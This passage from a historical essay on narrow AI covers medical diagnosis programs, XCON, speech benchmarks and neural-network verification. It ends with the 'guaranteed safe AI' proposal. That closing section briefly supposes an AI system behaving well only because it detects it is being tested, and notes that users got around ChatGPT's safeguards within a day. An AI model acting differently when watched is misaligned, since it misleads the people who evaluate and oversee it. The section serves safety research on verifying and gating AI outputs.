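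These results support Miller and Masarie. A program that misses at least 29% of diagnoses is a bad oracle, but it could still be a useful assistant if it adds two good ideas and doctors can pick them out. Berner and colleagues did not test whether doctors could do this. Charles Friedman, a specialist in medical informatics, and colleagues tested it in 1999 with QMR and Iliad. They asked 216 doctors and medical students to list possible diagnoses for difficult cases before and after using one of the programs. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before and 45.4% after. The gain was real but small, and a doctor would have to decide whether it justified the time spent typing.

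### Pathfinder and the value of mathematics

INTERNIST-1's scores and MYCIN's certainty factors came from a period when AI researchers distrusted probability theory. Heckerman and colleagues recount that early medical programs based on simple Bayes performed well, and several were more accurate than experienced doctors. But critics in the early 1970s argued that these programs covered unrealistically small areas, and that assuming independence would cause serious errors in larger ones. One group found that a program's accuracy fell as it used more features.

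Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, was a good test of this argument. It helped pathologists diagnose over 60 lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope, which general pathologists find difficult. In a study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, experts had to change as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

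The developers shared the doubts about simple Bayes, so they first used a scoring method loosely inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability for weighing evidence. Later they switched the program to simple Bayes without telling Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who had supplied its knowledge. After a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman (2013) tells this story and reports a formal comparison in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first presented in 1988. All the methods used the same probabilities from Nathwani, who rated their output on 24 cases without knowing which method had produced it. The team also compared each method's leading diagnosis with the best choice according to his own judgement of the case.

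| Method | Nathwani's rating (out of 10) | Agreed with his best choice (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 |
| Odds updating | 7.33 | 17 |
| Method inspired by Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 |

The method inspired by Dempster–Shafer couldn't count evidence against a disease. Even if a finding ruled a disease out, the disease kept its old score.

Odds updating is the formula that PROSPECTOR used for ore, and it is closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors. An example based on Heckerman's figures shows how it differs from simple Bayes. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, A, B or C, which are equally likely at first. A certain finding occurs in 80% of patients with A, 60% with B and 20% with C. If the pathologist sees it, simple Bayes gives a probability for A of

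0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 50%

The same calculation gives 37.5% for B and 12.5% for C. Odds updating instead multiplies the odds of A by how many times more common the finding is with A than without it. Patients without A have B or C, so on average 40% of them have the finding. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, which raises the odds of A from 1:2 to 1:1, or 50% again.

The methods part ways as evidence builds up. Suppose the pathologist sees ten different findings, each with these same frequencies:

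| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one finding, either method | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| After ten findings, simple Bayes | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| After ten findings, odds updating | 57% | 43% | 0% |

Every finding favours A over B, so the patient very probably has A. Odds updating fails to show this because it compares B with a fixed mixture of A and C. Each finding is slightly more common with B than with this mixture, so the probability of B keeps rising. By the tenth finding C is practically impossible, so the program should compare B with A alone. The raw probabilities then add up to more than 100%, and the program has to scale them down.

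Even so, odds updating produced equally good diagnoses in the 24 cases. Its probabilities were too cautious, but the right disease still tended to rank first. If that was also true of MYCIN, its certainty factors may have reduced its accuracy only slightly.

The team then replaced simple Bayes with a Bayesian network that represented how features depend on one another. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared the two versions on 53 cases. Nathwani's average rating rose from 7.99 to 8.94, and the number of diagnoses that matched the standard rose from 47 to 50. The network took about 40 more hours to build.

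The gain of three matches doesn't reflect the severity of the errors, and some wrong diagnoses are far worse than others. Mistaking a harmless virus for cat-scratch disease means a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, while mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for glandular fever can be fatal. The team therefore measured errors in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The average loss per patient fell from 340 micromorts to 16. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, which makes the improvement worth about $6,000 per case. This figure depends on a handful of serious errors, and there was an 8% chance of a difference at least as large arising by luck.

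Only part of the improvement came from better mathematics. Heckerman and Nathwani examined the 12 cases in which the network did much better. The pathologist had reported features that depended on each other in only three. In five, the network helped indirectly, because Nathwani gave better estimates when he could break a hard question into easier ones. In two, the improvement came from what he had learned since building the first version.

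Nathwani also both supplied Pathfinder's knowledge and judged its performance, so the study shows how well the program reproduced his reasoning, not how often it found the true disease. The team had good reason to use his judgement, because in a separate study with the true diagnosis as the standard, a non-expert's mistakes at the microscope completely hid the difference between the two versions. Probability theory clearly improved the program, but a community pathologist might have gained more from help recognising what was on the slide. Pathologists were using a commercial version, Intellipath, by the early 1990s, although the evaluation doesn't show whether their patients benefited.

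### Computer-aided mammography

Software for reading breast X-rays became far more widespread than any of these systems. It marked suspicious spots, which the radiologist was supposed to check only after reading the image unaided. US regulators approved the first such product in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon began paying clinics extra for using the software. By 2008, clinics used it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

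Early results were promising. Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, had radiologists record their opinion of 12,860 mammograms before and after they saw the computer's marks. The marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the share of women called back for more tests from 6.5% to 7.7%.

Larger studies of everyday practice found no such benefit. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) analysed about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women who correctly got the all-clear fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms.

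In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied some 626,000 newer, digital mammograms, most of them read with the software. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without it. Those who used it only some of the time missed more cancers when they had it. The study largely answered two possible objections to the earlier one, that few facilities had the software and that their radiologists were still getting used to it.

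Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between clinics or patients could have hidden a small benefit. Radiologists in everyday practice may also have relied on the marks and looked less carefully elsewhere. They could hardly do this in Freer and Ulissey's study, where they had to commit to an opinion before seeing the marks.

The software's popularity is weak evidence that it worked. A clinic received the extra payment whether or not the software helped, and a missed cancer might not be discovered for a year or more. Banks that kept paying for Falcon, by contrast, could see their own fraud losses.

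By late 2026, AI was far ahead of doctors on some tests of diagnostic accuracy. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

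## Which explanations survive a comparison with the failures?

To see why some systems succeeded, we have to compare them with projects that had some of the same advantages and still failed or fell out of use. Falcon had a narrow task, fast computers and plenty of data, but so did the mammography software, and large studies found no benefit from it. In this comparison, a bounded task and a good fit with users' work are the best-supported causes of success. Mathematical methods were essential in some fields, such as speech recognition, but several successful systems did without them.

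### XCON: a success that needed constant repair

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of its machines were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, chosen from a list of about 420. Staff called technical editors checked that the parts would work together, added anything missing, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Digital had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary software and failed.

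McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes the program he began writing for this task at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978. He called it R1, and Digital renamed it XCON. Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options at each, so there were about 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 478 digits. XCON avoided searching through them because its rules contained enough knowledge to choose correctly at each step, so it almost never had to undo a choice.

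Each rule applied to one part of the job, such as putting circuit boards into slots. Suppose one rule says to put a board in any free slot of the right type, and another says that if the board connects terminals, the program must first check for space on a panel. Both rules fit a terminal board, and XCON would apply the second because it is more specific. This let McDermott add exceptions without rewriting the general rules. He needed a lot of exceptions:

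| Date | Number of rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | Program rewritten without redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | Gaps filled and new functions added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the US covered |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

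In late 1979 Digital tested XCON on 50 recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the orders (76%) were right. This just met McDermott's commitment of 75%. But the team corrected the program after each batch of ten, so the 76% isn't the accuracy of any single version.

Digital expected XCON to reach 90% soon after it entered regular use in January 1980. Instead, from May to December, the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott writes that the reports divided fairly evenly among five causes. Two were errors in the order as entered and confusion by the person reporting. The other three, all faults in XCON's rules or its component data, would account for about 24% of orders, much the same as in the test, so XCON had probably not got worse. Digital had expected too much of a program that had processed only a tiny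 fraction of the possible orders.

One complaint was about something XCON did as its designers intended. About 20% of orders lacked a necessary part, and XCON added it. But the plant assembled what it could while someone asked the customer about the missing part, so the technicians couldn't use a diagram that included it. The developers made XCON produce a second diagram without the part, which took less than a month of work.

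The original program had taken less than one person-year to build. Digital set up a 12-person group to look after it: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain the rules and three to fit the program into the company's procedures. Polit, who worked at Digital, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of XCON's maintainers were engineers with no expertise in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital later gave new recruits a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

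Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON still performed satisfactorily with 6,200 rules but was getting harder to change. If half the rules changed each year, the maintainers were altering about 60 a week. Digital was already writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language designed to make rules easier to change.

Estimates of what XCON saved Digital range from $25 million to $40 million a year. They may differ partly because some include related programs such as XSEL, which helped salespeople choose components. If each of the 12 maintainers cost $100,000 a year, the group cost $1.2 million. XCON would therefore have been worth keeping even if it saved only a tenth of the lower estimate, although maintenance presumably cost more as the number of rules grew.

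Faster hardware explains little of this success. In August 1980 XCON moved to a slower computer, and the average processing time per order rose from about five minutes to 15. Digital still extended XCON to all its US assembly plants that year. A software improvement, a new version of the rule interpreter, was expected to cut the time to a minute and a half on the same machine.

The choice of task probably mattered much more. Digital's bigger problem was its older PDP-11 line, which had over ten times as many components and looser rules for combining them. McDermott and a colleague nearly started there. He thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted XCON. This is a guess, but McDermott had every reason to credit his own methods instead.

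### The Fifth Generation project

XCON's success and a large Japanese project helped set off the boom in expert systems. Polit recalls that American corporations became interested around 1982, the year Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project. The ministry planned to spend ten years developing computers for AI, and brought engineers from the country's main computer manufacturers to a new institute in Tokyo. The project eventually cost about $400 million.

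Its designers based everything on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers questions by proving things from them. For example, a programmer might enter who is whose parent, along with this rule:

X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

To find Ann's grandchildren, the computer looks up her children and then the children of each. If Ann has four children, four processors can each look up the children of one. The engineers hoped much larger problems would split up in the same way, and aimed for machines that could perform up to a billion inference steps a second.

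Much of the hardware worked. By 1992 the institute had built prototypes with hundreds of processors, which could perform over 100 million inferences a second. But the project's main language for parallel machines made each process commit to the first suitable rule it found, so that the processors didn't have to keep track of one another's abandoned attempts. Programmers who wanted the computer to go back and try alternatives had to write that search themselves, although automatic search had been a large part of logic programming's appeal.

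The project's researchers wrote programs for designing circuits, comparing proteins and reasoning about legal cases, but mainly to demonstrate the machines. No customer was waiting for the results or reporting mistakes, as Digital's assembly plants had done. When the project ended, the ministry offered the software free to anyone, but few people outside research used it.

The lack of a bounded problem may not be the whole explanation. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly in those ten years that special machines had trouble competing, as they had in the American market for AI hardware. A project with real customers might have noticed this sooner and moved its software to standard computers, or it might have lost them. Some of the organisers saw the project as basic research and a way to train engineers, and by that standard it did better. Still, the project shows that powerful hardware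 and rigorous logic were not enough to produce useful AI.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The self-driving vehicle in DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had a more definite purpose. Martin Marietta built it near Denver, with a video camera and a laser scanner to detect obstacles. To follow a road, its software sorted the points in each image into road and not-road, largely by colour, then found the road's edges and steered between them. This method fails when the colours change. A shadow across the road can look more like the dark ground beside it than like sunlit tarmac, so the software may treat the shadow as the end of the road.

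In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of test road at walking pace. Within about two years it could drive several kilometres and reach about 20 kilometres an hour. Despite this progress, it was still far from a vehicle the Army could use to cross unfamiliar country, and DARPA soon stopped developing it.

*Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* points out that Strategic Computing was unusual among large national programmes because its goals required major advances in the underlying technology. McDermott thought XCON's task was about the right size because it was hard enough to be interesting but didn't push existing techniques very far. Strategic Computing's vehicle needed breakthroughs in computer vision, and careful engineering could not guarantee those on schedule.

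Strategic Computing also put a lot of effort into general tools. Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002) subtitles its AI chapter "The Search for the Generic Expert System". General tools could be useful, since XCON was written in OPS, a general rule language that came out of earlier DARPA-funded research. But McDermott had a specific problem to try OPS on, and experts who told him when the answers were wrong.

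Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, who had also received money from Strategic Computing, kept working on self-driving vehicles. In 1995, their minivan steered itself across most of the United States. Its task was easier than the Army vehicle's because it stayed mostly on highways and a person operated the accelerator and brakes. Narrowing the task clearly helped, but the minivan also benefited from several more years of progress in computers and vision research.

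### Comparing the cases

The table compares these three projects with some systems from earlier sections. "Mathematical methods" means probability, statistics and optimisation, so the Fifth Generation's logic doesn't count. The entries are rough judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| System | Bounded task | Adequate hardware | Mathematical methods | Available data | Quick feedback on errors | Fit with users' work | Result |
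|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCON | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Used for years |
| DART | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Routine use |
| Falcon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routine use |
| PUFF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routine use |
| Mammography software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Wide use, no benefit found |
| QMR | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Some use |
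| MYCIN | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Never used on the wards |
| Fifth Generation | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Little use outside research |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Cancelled |

Mathematical methods weren't necessary for success, because XCON, DART and PUFF all worked well without depending on them. A bounded task wasn't sufficient, because MYCIN had one and still failed. Hardware wasn't sufficient either, because the Fifth Generation had it and also failed.

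XCON, DART, Falcon and PUFF all had a bounded task, but that is partly because they were chosen for a history of narrow AI. They are therefore limited evidence that success requires a bounded task. Better evidence comes from comparing different versions of a task, such as the VAX with the PDP-11, or steering on a highway with driving across country.

A system seems to have needed a minimum amount of computing power for its task. The Autonomous Land Vehicle probably had too little, and MYCIN's slow shared computer made consultations tedious. Above that minimum, more speed helped less than the growth of computing power over the period would suggest. The solver measurements are consistent with this, because faster hardware helped solvers mostly on problems that better algorithms had already made solvable.

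PUFF and MYCIN used the same reasoning software, but only PUFF entered routine use. PUFF did better on data, feedback and fit with users' work, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the three mattered most.

In the table, Falcon and the mammography software differ only in feedback. This suggests that a system can become popular without quick feedback, but that nobody can then be sure it does any good. Medicare's extra payments probably also helped make the mammography software popular.

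Every widely used system fitted its users' work, but that fit may be partly a result of success rather than a cause. XCON fitted the plants' procedures badly until Digital changed the program, and Digital did so because XCON was already useful. MYCIN might have fitted hospitals better if anyone had paid for a few more years of changes.

This suggests that success also depended on having somebody to maintain the system, which the usual explanation omits. In a 1995 study, Gill used telephone calls to trace many of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were thriving. The most significant factors in the failures were managerial, such as users not accepting the system, developers leaving, difficulty in moving from development to maintenance, and changes in the organisation's priorities. Poor technical performance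 and disappointing economic returns didn't seem to be the cause.

Unlike the table, Gill's study didn't select systems for being famous, which makes it better evidence in that respect. Its main weakness is that people may prefer to remember that a project ended because of a reorganisation rather than because it never worked well. The study also helps explain why the term "expert system" disappeared. Both rival stories appear to be partly true, since most early systems did vanish, but often for reasons that had little to do with the technology.

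Companies at the time had much less evidence. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. A manager who generalised from it would have been relying on a system with an unusually suitable task and a 12-person maintenance group.

The table has the same problem on a slightly larger scale. Six causes, each present or absent, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and nine systems can cover at most nine of them. Falcon had all six advantages, so its success alone can't show which ones it needed. The table also includes only systems that people wrote about, and a poor fit with users is easier to see after a project has failed. The table is enough to reject some claims that a single cause was necessary or sufficient, but not to measure how much each cause contributed.

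### Scientific standards and the common task method

The usual explanation also credits AI's recovery to "scientific standards". This cause applies to whole fields rather than individual systems, and speech recognition is the clearest example. The goal of DARPA's first large speech programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, was a system that could understand sentences drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary, with errors on fewer than 10% of them. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met this goal, getting 95% of sentences correct, while a rival system from BBN got 44%.

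It is hard to tell from these figures which system recognised speech better, because each group chose its own task. Dennis Klatt reported in his 1977 review of the programme that Harpy had to choose among about 33 possible words on average at each point in a sentence, and BBN's system among about 196. DARPA didn't continue the programme.

When DARPA returned to speech research in the 1980s, as part of Strategic Computing, it switched to the common task method, in which research groups work on a shared dataset, a fixed formula scores their systems, and everyone can see the results. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the tests. It gave every group the same training recordings and kept back others for the test, so a group couldn't tune its system to the answers.

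One early dataset consisted of people reading questions about naval ships aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The main score was the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with the correct words in the way that requires the fewest corrections, then calculates

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ number of words actually spoken

If someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the recogniser produces "show tall ships the gulf now", the output has one wrong word ("tall"), one missing ("in") and one extra ("now"). That is three errors against six spoken words, so the error rate is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%. The formula counts every error equally, although losing "the" would hardly matter and mistaking one ship's name for another might matter a lot.

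Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, a speech recogniser from the late 1980s based on hidden Markov models, shows why the task, including the grammar, had to be the same for every group. On the naval questions, it got 96% of words right with a grammar that allowed an average of about 20 choices for the next word, 94% with 60 choices, and only 71% when any word could follow any other. If each group had chosen its own grammar, the scores would have been as hard to compare as those from the 1970s.

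Error rates fell steadily once the tests began, and the organisers kept moving to harder material. On newspaper articles read aloud, the best systems' error rate fell from about 12% in 1993 to about 7% a year later. The common task method was only part of the reason. Computers were getting faster, the groups had more text and speech to train on, and researchers had already developed hidden Markov models for speech in the 1970s. But the shared tests made it obvious when a method worked, and other groups could adopt it within a year. The tests also made it much harder to impress a funder with a few chosen examples.

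Such "scientific standards" therefore probably sped up progress in speech recognition, but they were not necessary for narrow AI in general. XCON and DART never entered a public contest. Their users tested them instead, which worked because the users could see mistakes and report them. A shared benchmark is more useful when researchers have little contact with users, as was true of most speech recognition researchers in the 1980s.

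That distance is also the method's main weakness. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) that her field had become too absorbed in benchmarks. She examined papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2011. Of the 148 that included experiments, over a third used datasets from one standard collection, and only one discussed what its results meant for the field the data came from.

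Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for identifying irises but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat, though the two scores would look the same in a table. She wanted researchers to aim for results outside the laboratory, such as a life saved by a recommended diagnosis or $100 million saved by better decisions. Such goals are harder to compare and may take years to reach, and benchmarks were meant to avoid both problems.

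The speech tests give evidence for both sides. Gains on read newspaper text carried over to real products, because dictating a letter is much like reading aloud. Companies were selling continuous dictation programs by 1997. But the best systems got over 40% of the words wrong when the tests turned to recordings of ordinary telephone conversations in the mid-1990s, where people mumble, interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished.

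## Did formal verification pass into AI safety?

Formal verification is the clearest case of older methods passing directly into AI safety research. Researchers modified algorithms used inside solvers and applied them to prove properties of neural networks. So far these proofs cover fairly small networks and narrow properties. Some researchers want to go much further and prove that powerful AI systems won't harm people, which would require mathematical descriptions of the world and of harm.

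### Proof by searching for a mistake

In 1994 it emerged that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong because a table inside the chip lacked a few entries. Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. No company could have tested every case, since there are more than 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers. The fault prompted Intel and its competitors to make formal verification a regular part of chip design over the following years, especially for arithmetic.

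One way to prove a circuit correct is to use a solver to search for an input on which the circuit breaks its specification. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the circuit meets the specification for every input. The same approach works for a neural network if someone can describe the network in a form the solver accepts.

Most of a neural network is easy to describe, because each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. The difficulty is the next step, in which the neuron applies an "activation function" to the total. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: y = max(0, x). Its graph has a bend at zero, so linear constraints alone can't describe it exactly. Mixed-integer programming can, with the help of a switch, a, that must be 0 or 1. If x lies between −2 and 3, the constraints are:

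- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ 3a
- y ≤ x + 2(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this gives y = x, and since y can't be negative, neither can x. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. In each case the remaining upper limit on y excludes nothing, because x is always between −2 and 3. The constraints therefore reproduce the neuron exactly.

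As in the example with the ships, the solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If x = 1, setting a to 0.6 lets y be as high as 1.8, although the neuron's true output is 1. The solver may then have to branch on the switch to rule out outputs that the network can't produce. With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of switches, so a verifier has to avoid trying most of them.

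### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented Reluplex, a program that avoids most of this branching. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints that George Dantzig devised in 1947. The version they used starts with values that may break some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex also lets the values break the ReLU rule temporarily.

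Their example is a network with one input, x, and two neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network's output is the sum of the two. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex answers the question like this:

1. Every value starts at 0. The network's output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so the program raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
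3. The first neuron now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. The program raises the neuron's input to 0.5.
4. The first neuron's input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should. Every constraint now holds, so the answer is yes.

In the main experiments, the program split a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tracked the range of each value, because a neuron whose input must be positive, or must be negative, doesn't need to be split. After the program had split about 10% of the neurons, the ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others.

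Reluplex borrows from older solvers. Like a SAT solver with clause learning, it can jump back several splits after a contradiction. Katz and colleagues cite a paper on Grasp, the oldest solver in the time-leap experiment, for this technique. They also built their program on a modified version of GLPK, an open-source solver for linear programming. Reuse of the same algorithm, confirmed by a citation, is the strongest grade of evidence for influence. But not all of the borrowed methods come from AI. Dantzig's method belongs to operations research, and SAT solving comes as much from logic and chip design as from AI.

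The older solvers did not work well enough without modification. Katz and colleagues tested several solvers on eight simple problems about two networks, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Of the four SMT solvers tested, which extend SAT solving to formulas that include arithmetic, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Clark Barrett, who co-developed Reluplex, had earlier helped develop CVC4. Reluplex did better partly because it handled ReLUs directly, much as KTS had propagation code written specifically for transport.

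The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks that needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Developers had tested this kind of system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

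| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" gets a good enough score | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
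| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four versions) | 1 for each | Proved for all |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The last counterexample confirmed a real fault, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network. The 35 counterexamples to the second property came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away. The engineers decided that this behavior was acceptable, which meant the specification was wrong. If engineers can misstate what they want from a system with five inputs and five outputs, they will probably do so more often with a larger one.

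The proofs have two further limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee a correct answer. The proofs also covered only the advice. Proving that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision would have required a model of how both aircraft move.

Verification will also remain hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that any SAT formula can be turned into a question about a ReLU network. For instance, this expression represents the clause "A or B", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

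y = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

It gives 0 if A and B are both 0, and 1 otherwise. Verifying networks is therefore at least as hard as SAT in the worst case, though verifiers, like SAT solvers, can do well on the problems people care about.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers who verify neural networks have adopted the common task method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition they have held since 2020. Thirteen programs competed in 2026 on up to 3,618 questions about 553 networks. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

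The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The tests still included the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of just under two minutes per question. Reluplex had taken about 110 hours in total on the first property in the table above.

α,β-CROWN relies on bound propagation, which works out the range of each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. Take the network with two neurons again, and let x lie between −2 and 3. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 2, so their sum is at most 5. This is correct but too cautious, because the two neurons can't both be positive. If the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, the sum is at most 3 when x is positive and at most 2 when x is negative. One split is enough to prove that the output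 never exceeds 3.

α,β-CROWN uses sloping lines as limits instead of fixed numbers, which keeps them tighter, and graphics processors let it handle many cases at once. The older methods are still there too. It branches, adds cutting planes, and switches to mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. The program in fourth place, NeuralSAT, uses clause learning. Reluplex itself has descendants, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends it to the convolutional networks used for images.

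The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, over a thousand times as many as the image classifier.

Counting parameters also makes verification look more powerful than it is, because most of the properties are modest. A typical one is that small changes to a particular image won't change its label. Even this can require giving up accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed image classifiers he had trained to be easy to verify. One labelled 57% of images correctly, but for only 35% could α,β-CROWN prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel value changed by up to about 3% of its range. Ordinary networks label over 95% of the same images correctly, but without such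 guarantees.

Language is harder still to verify. One set of verification problems concerns recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with only about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every list within certain limits. A proof would not cover the language model, which might turn an unusual wording into a list outside those limits.

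Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and a newcomer made 955, partly because of a late bug. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is hard to check. In the long term, the organisers therefore want to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

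According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey by Thibaut Vidal and Julien Ferry, researchers also use solvers to certify that a model treats groups fairly, to find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and to test whether someone could reconstruct private training data from a published model. Vidal and Ferry point out that many different models are often about equally accurate on the same task. An organisation can then use a solver to look for one that is also simple or fair, often with little loss of accuracy.

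They add that machine learning and combinatorial optimisation long developed separately, so this transfer is recent. Most of these problems are hard in the worst case, and scale remains a challenge. Much of the work concerns models for tasks such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis. It fits a broad definition of AI safety, but it doesn't address AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

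Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to apply verification to that larger problem. They argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. They compare this to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and failures became rare only after engineers understood the theory better.

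Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar, with a range for each effect because patients differ. The specification might require the chance of blood sugar falling to a dangerous level on any day to be below one in a million. The verifier would check that the system's doses meet this limit for every patient and meal that the model allows. Reluplex had a specification and a verifier for ACAS Xu but no world model, so it could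 prove facts about the system's advice but not about whether aircraft would collide.

The verifier can check each of the AI system's outputs, such as a proposed dose, and block any that it can't prove safe, without analysing the system itself. This helps because the most capable AI systems are far too large for the programs in the competition to analyse. An operator could use a system that nobody understands, as long as its outputs are simple enough to check.

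The link to older verification research is strong. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the simplest form of their guarantee to traditional formal verification and cite work on it. Barrett, Sanjit Seshia and Jeannette Wing, who co-wrote the proposal, had all worked on formal methods long before it. For narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from hitting obstacles, engineers can also reuse existing verification methods.

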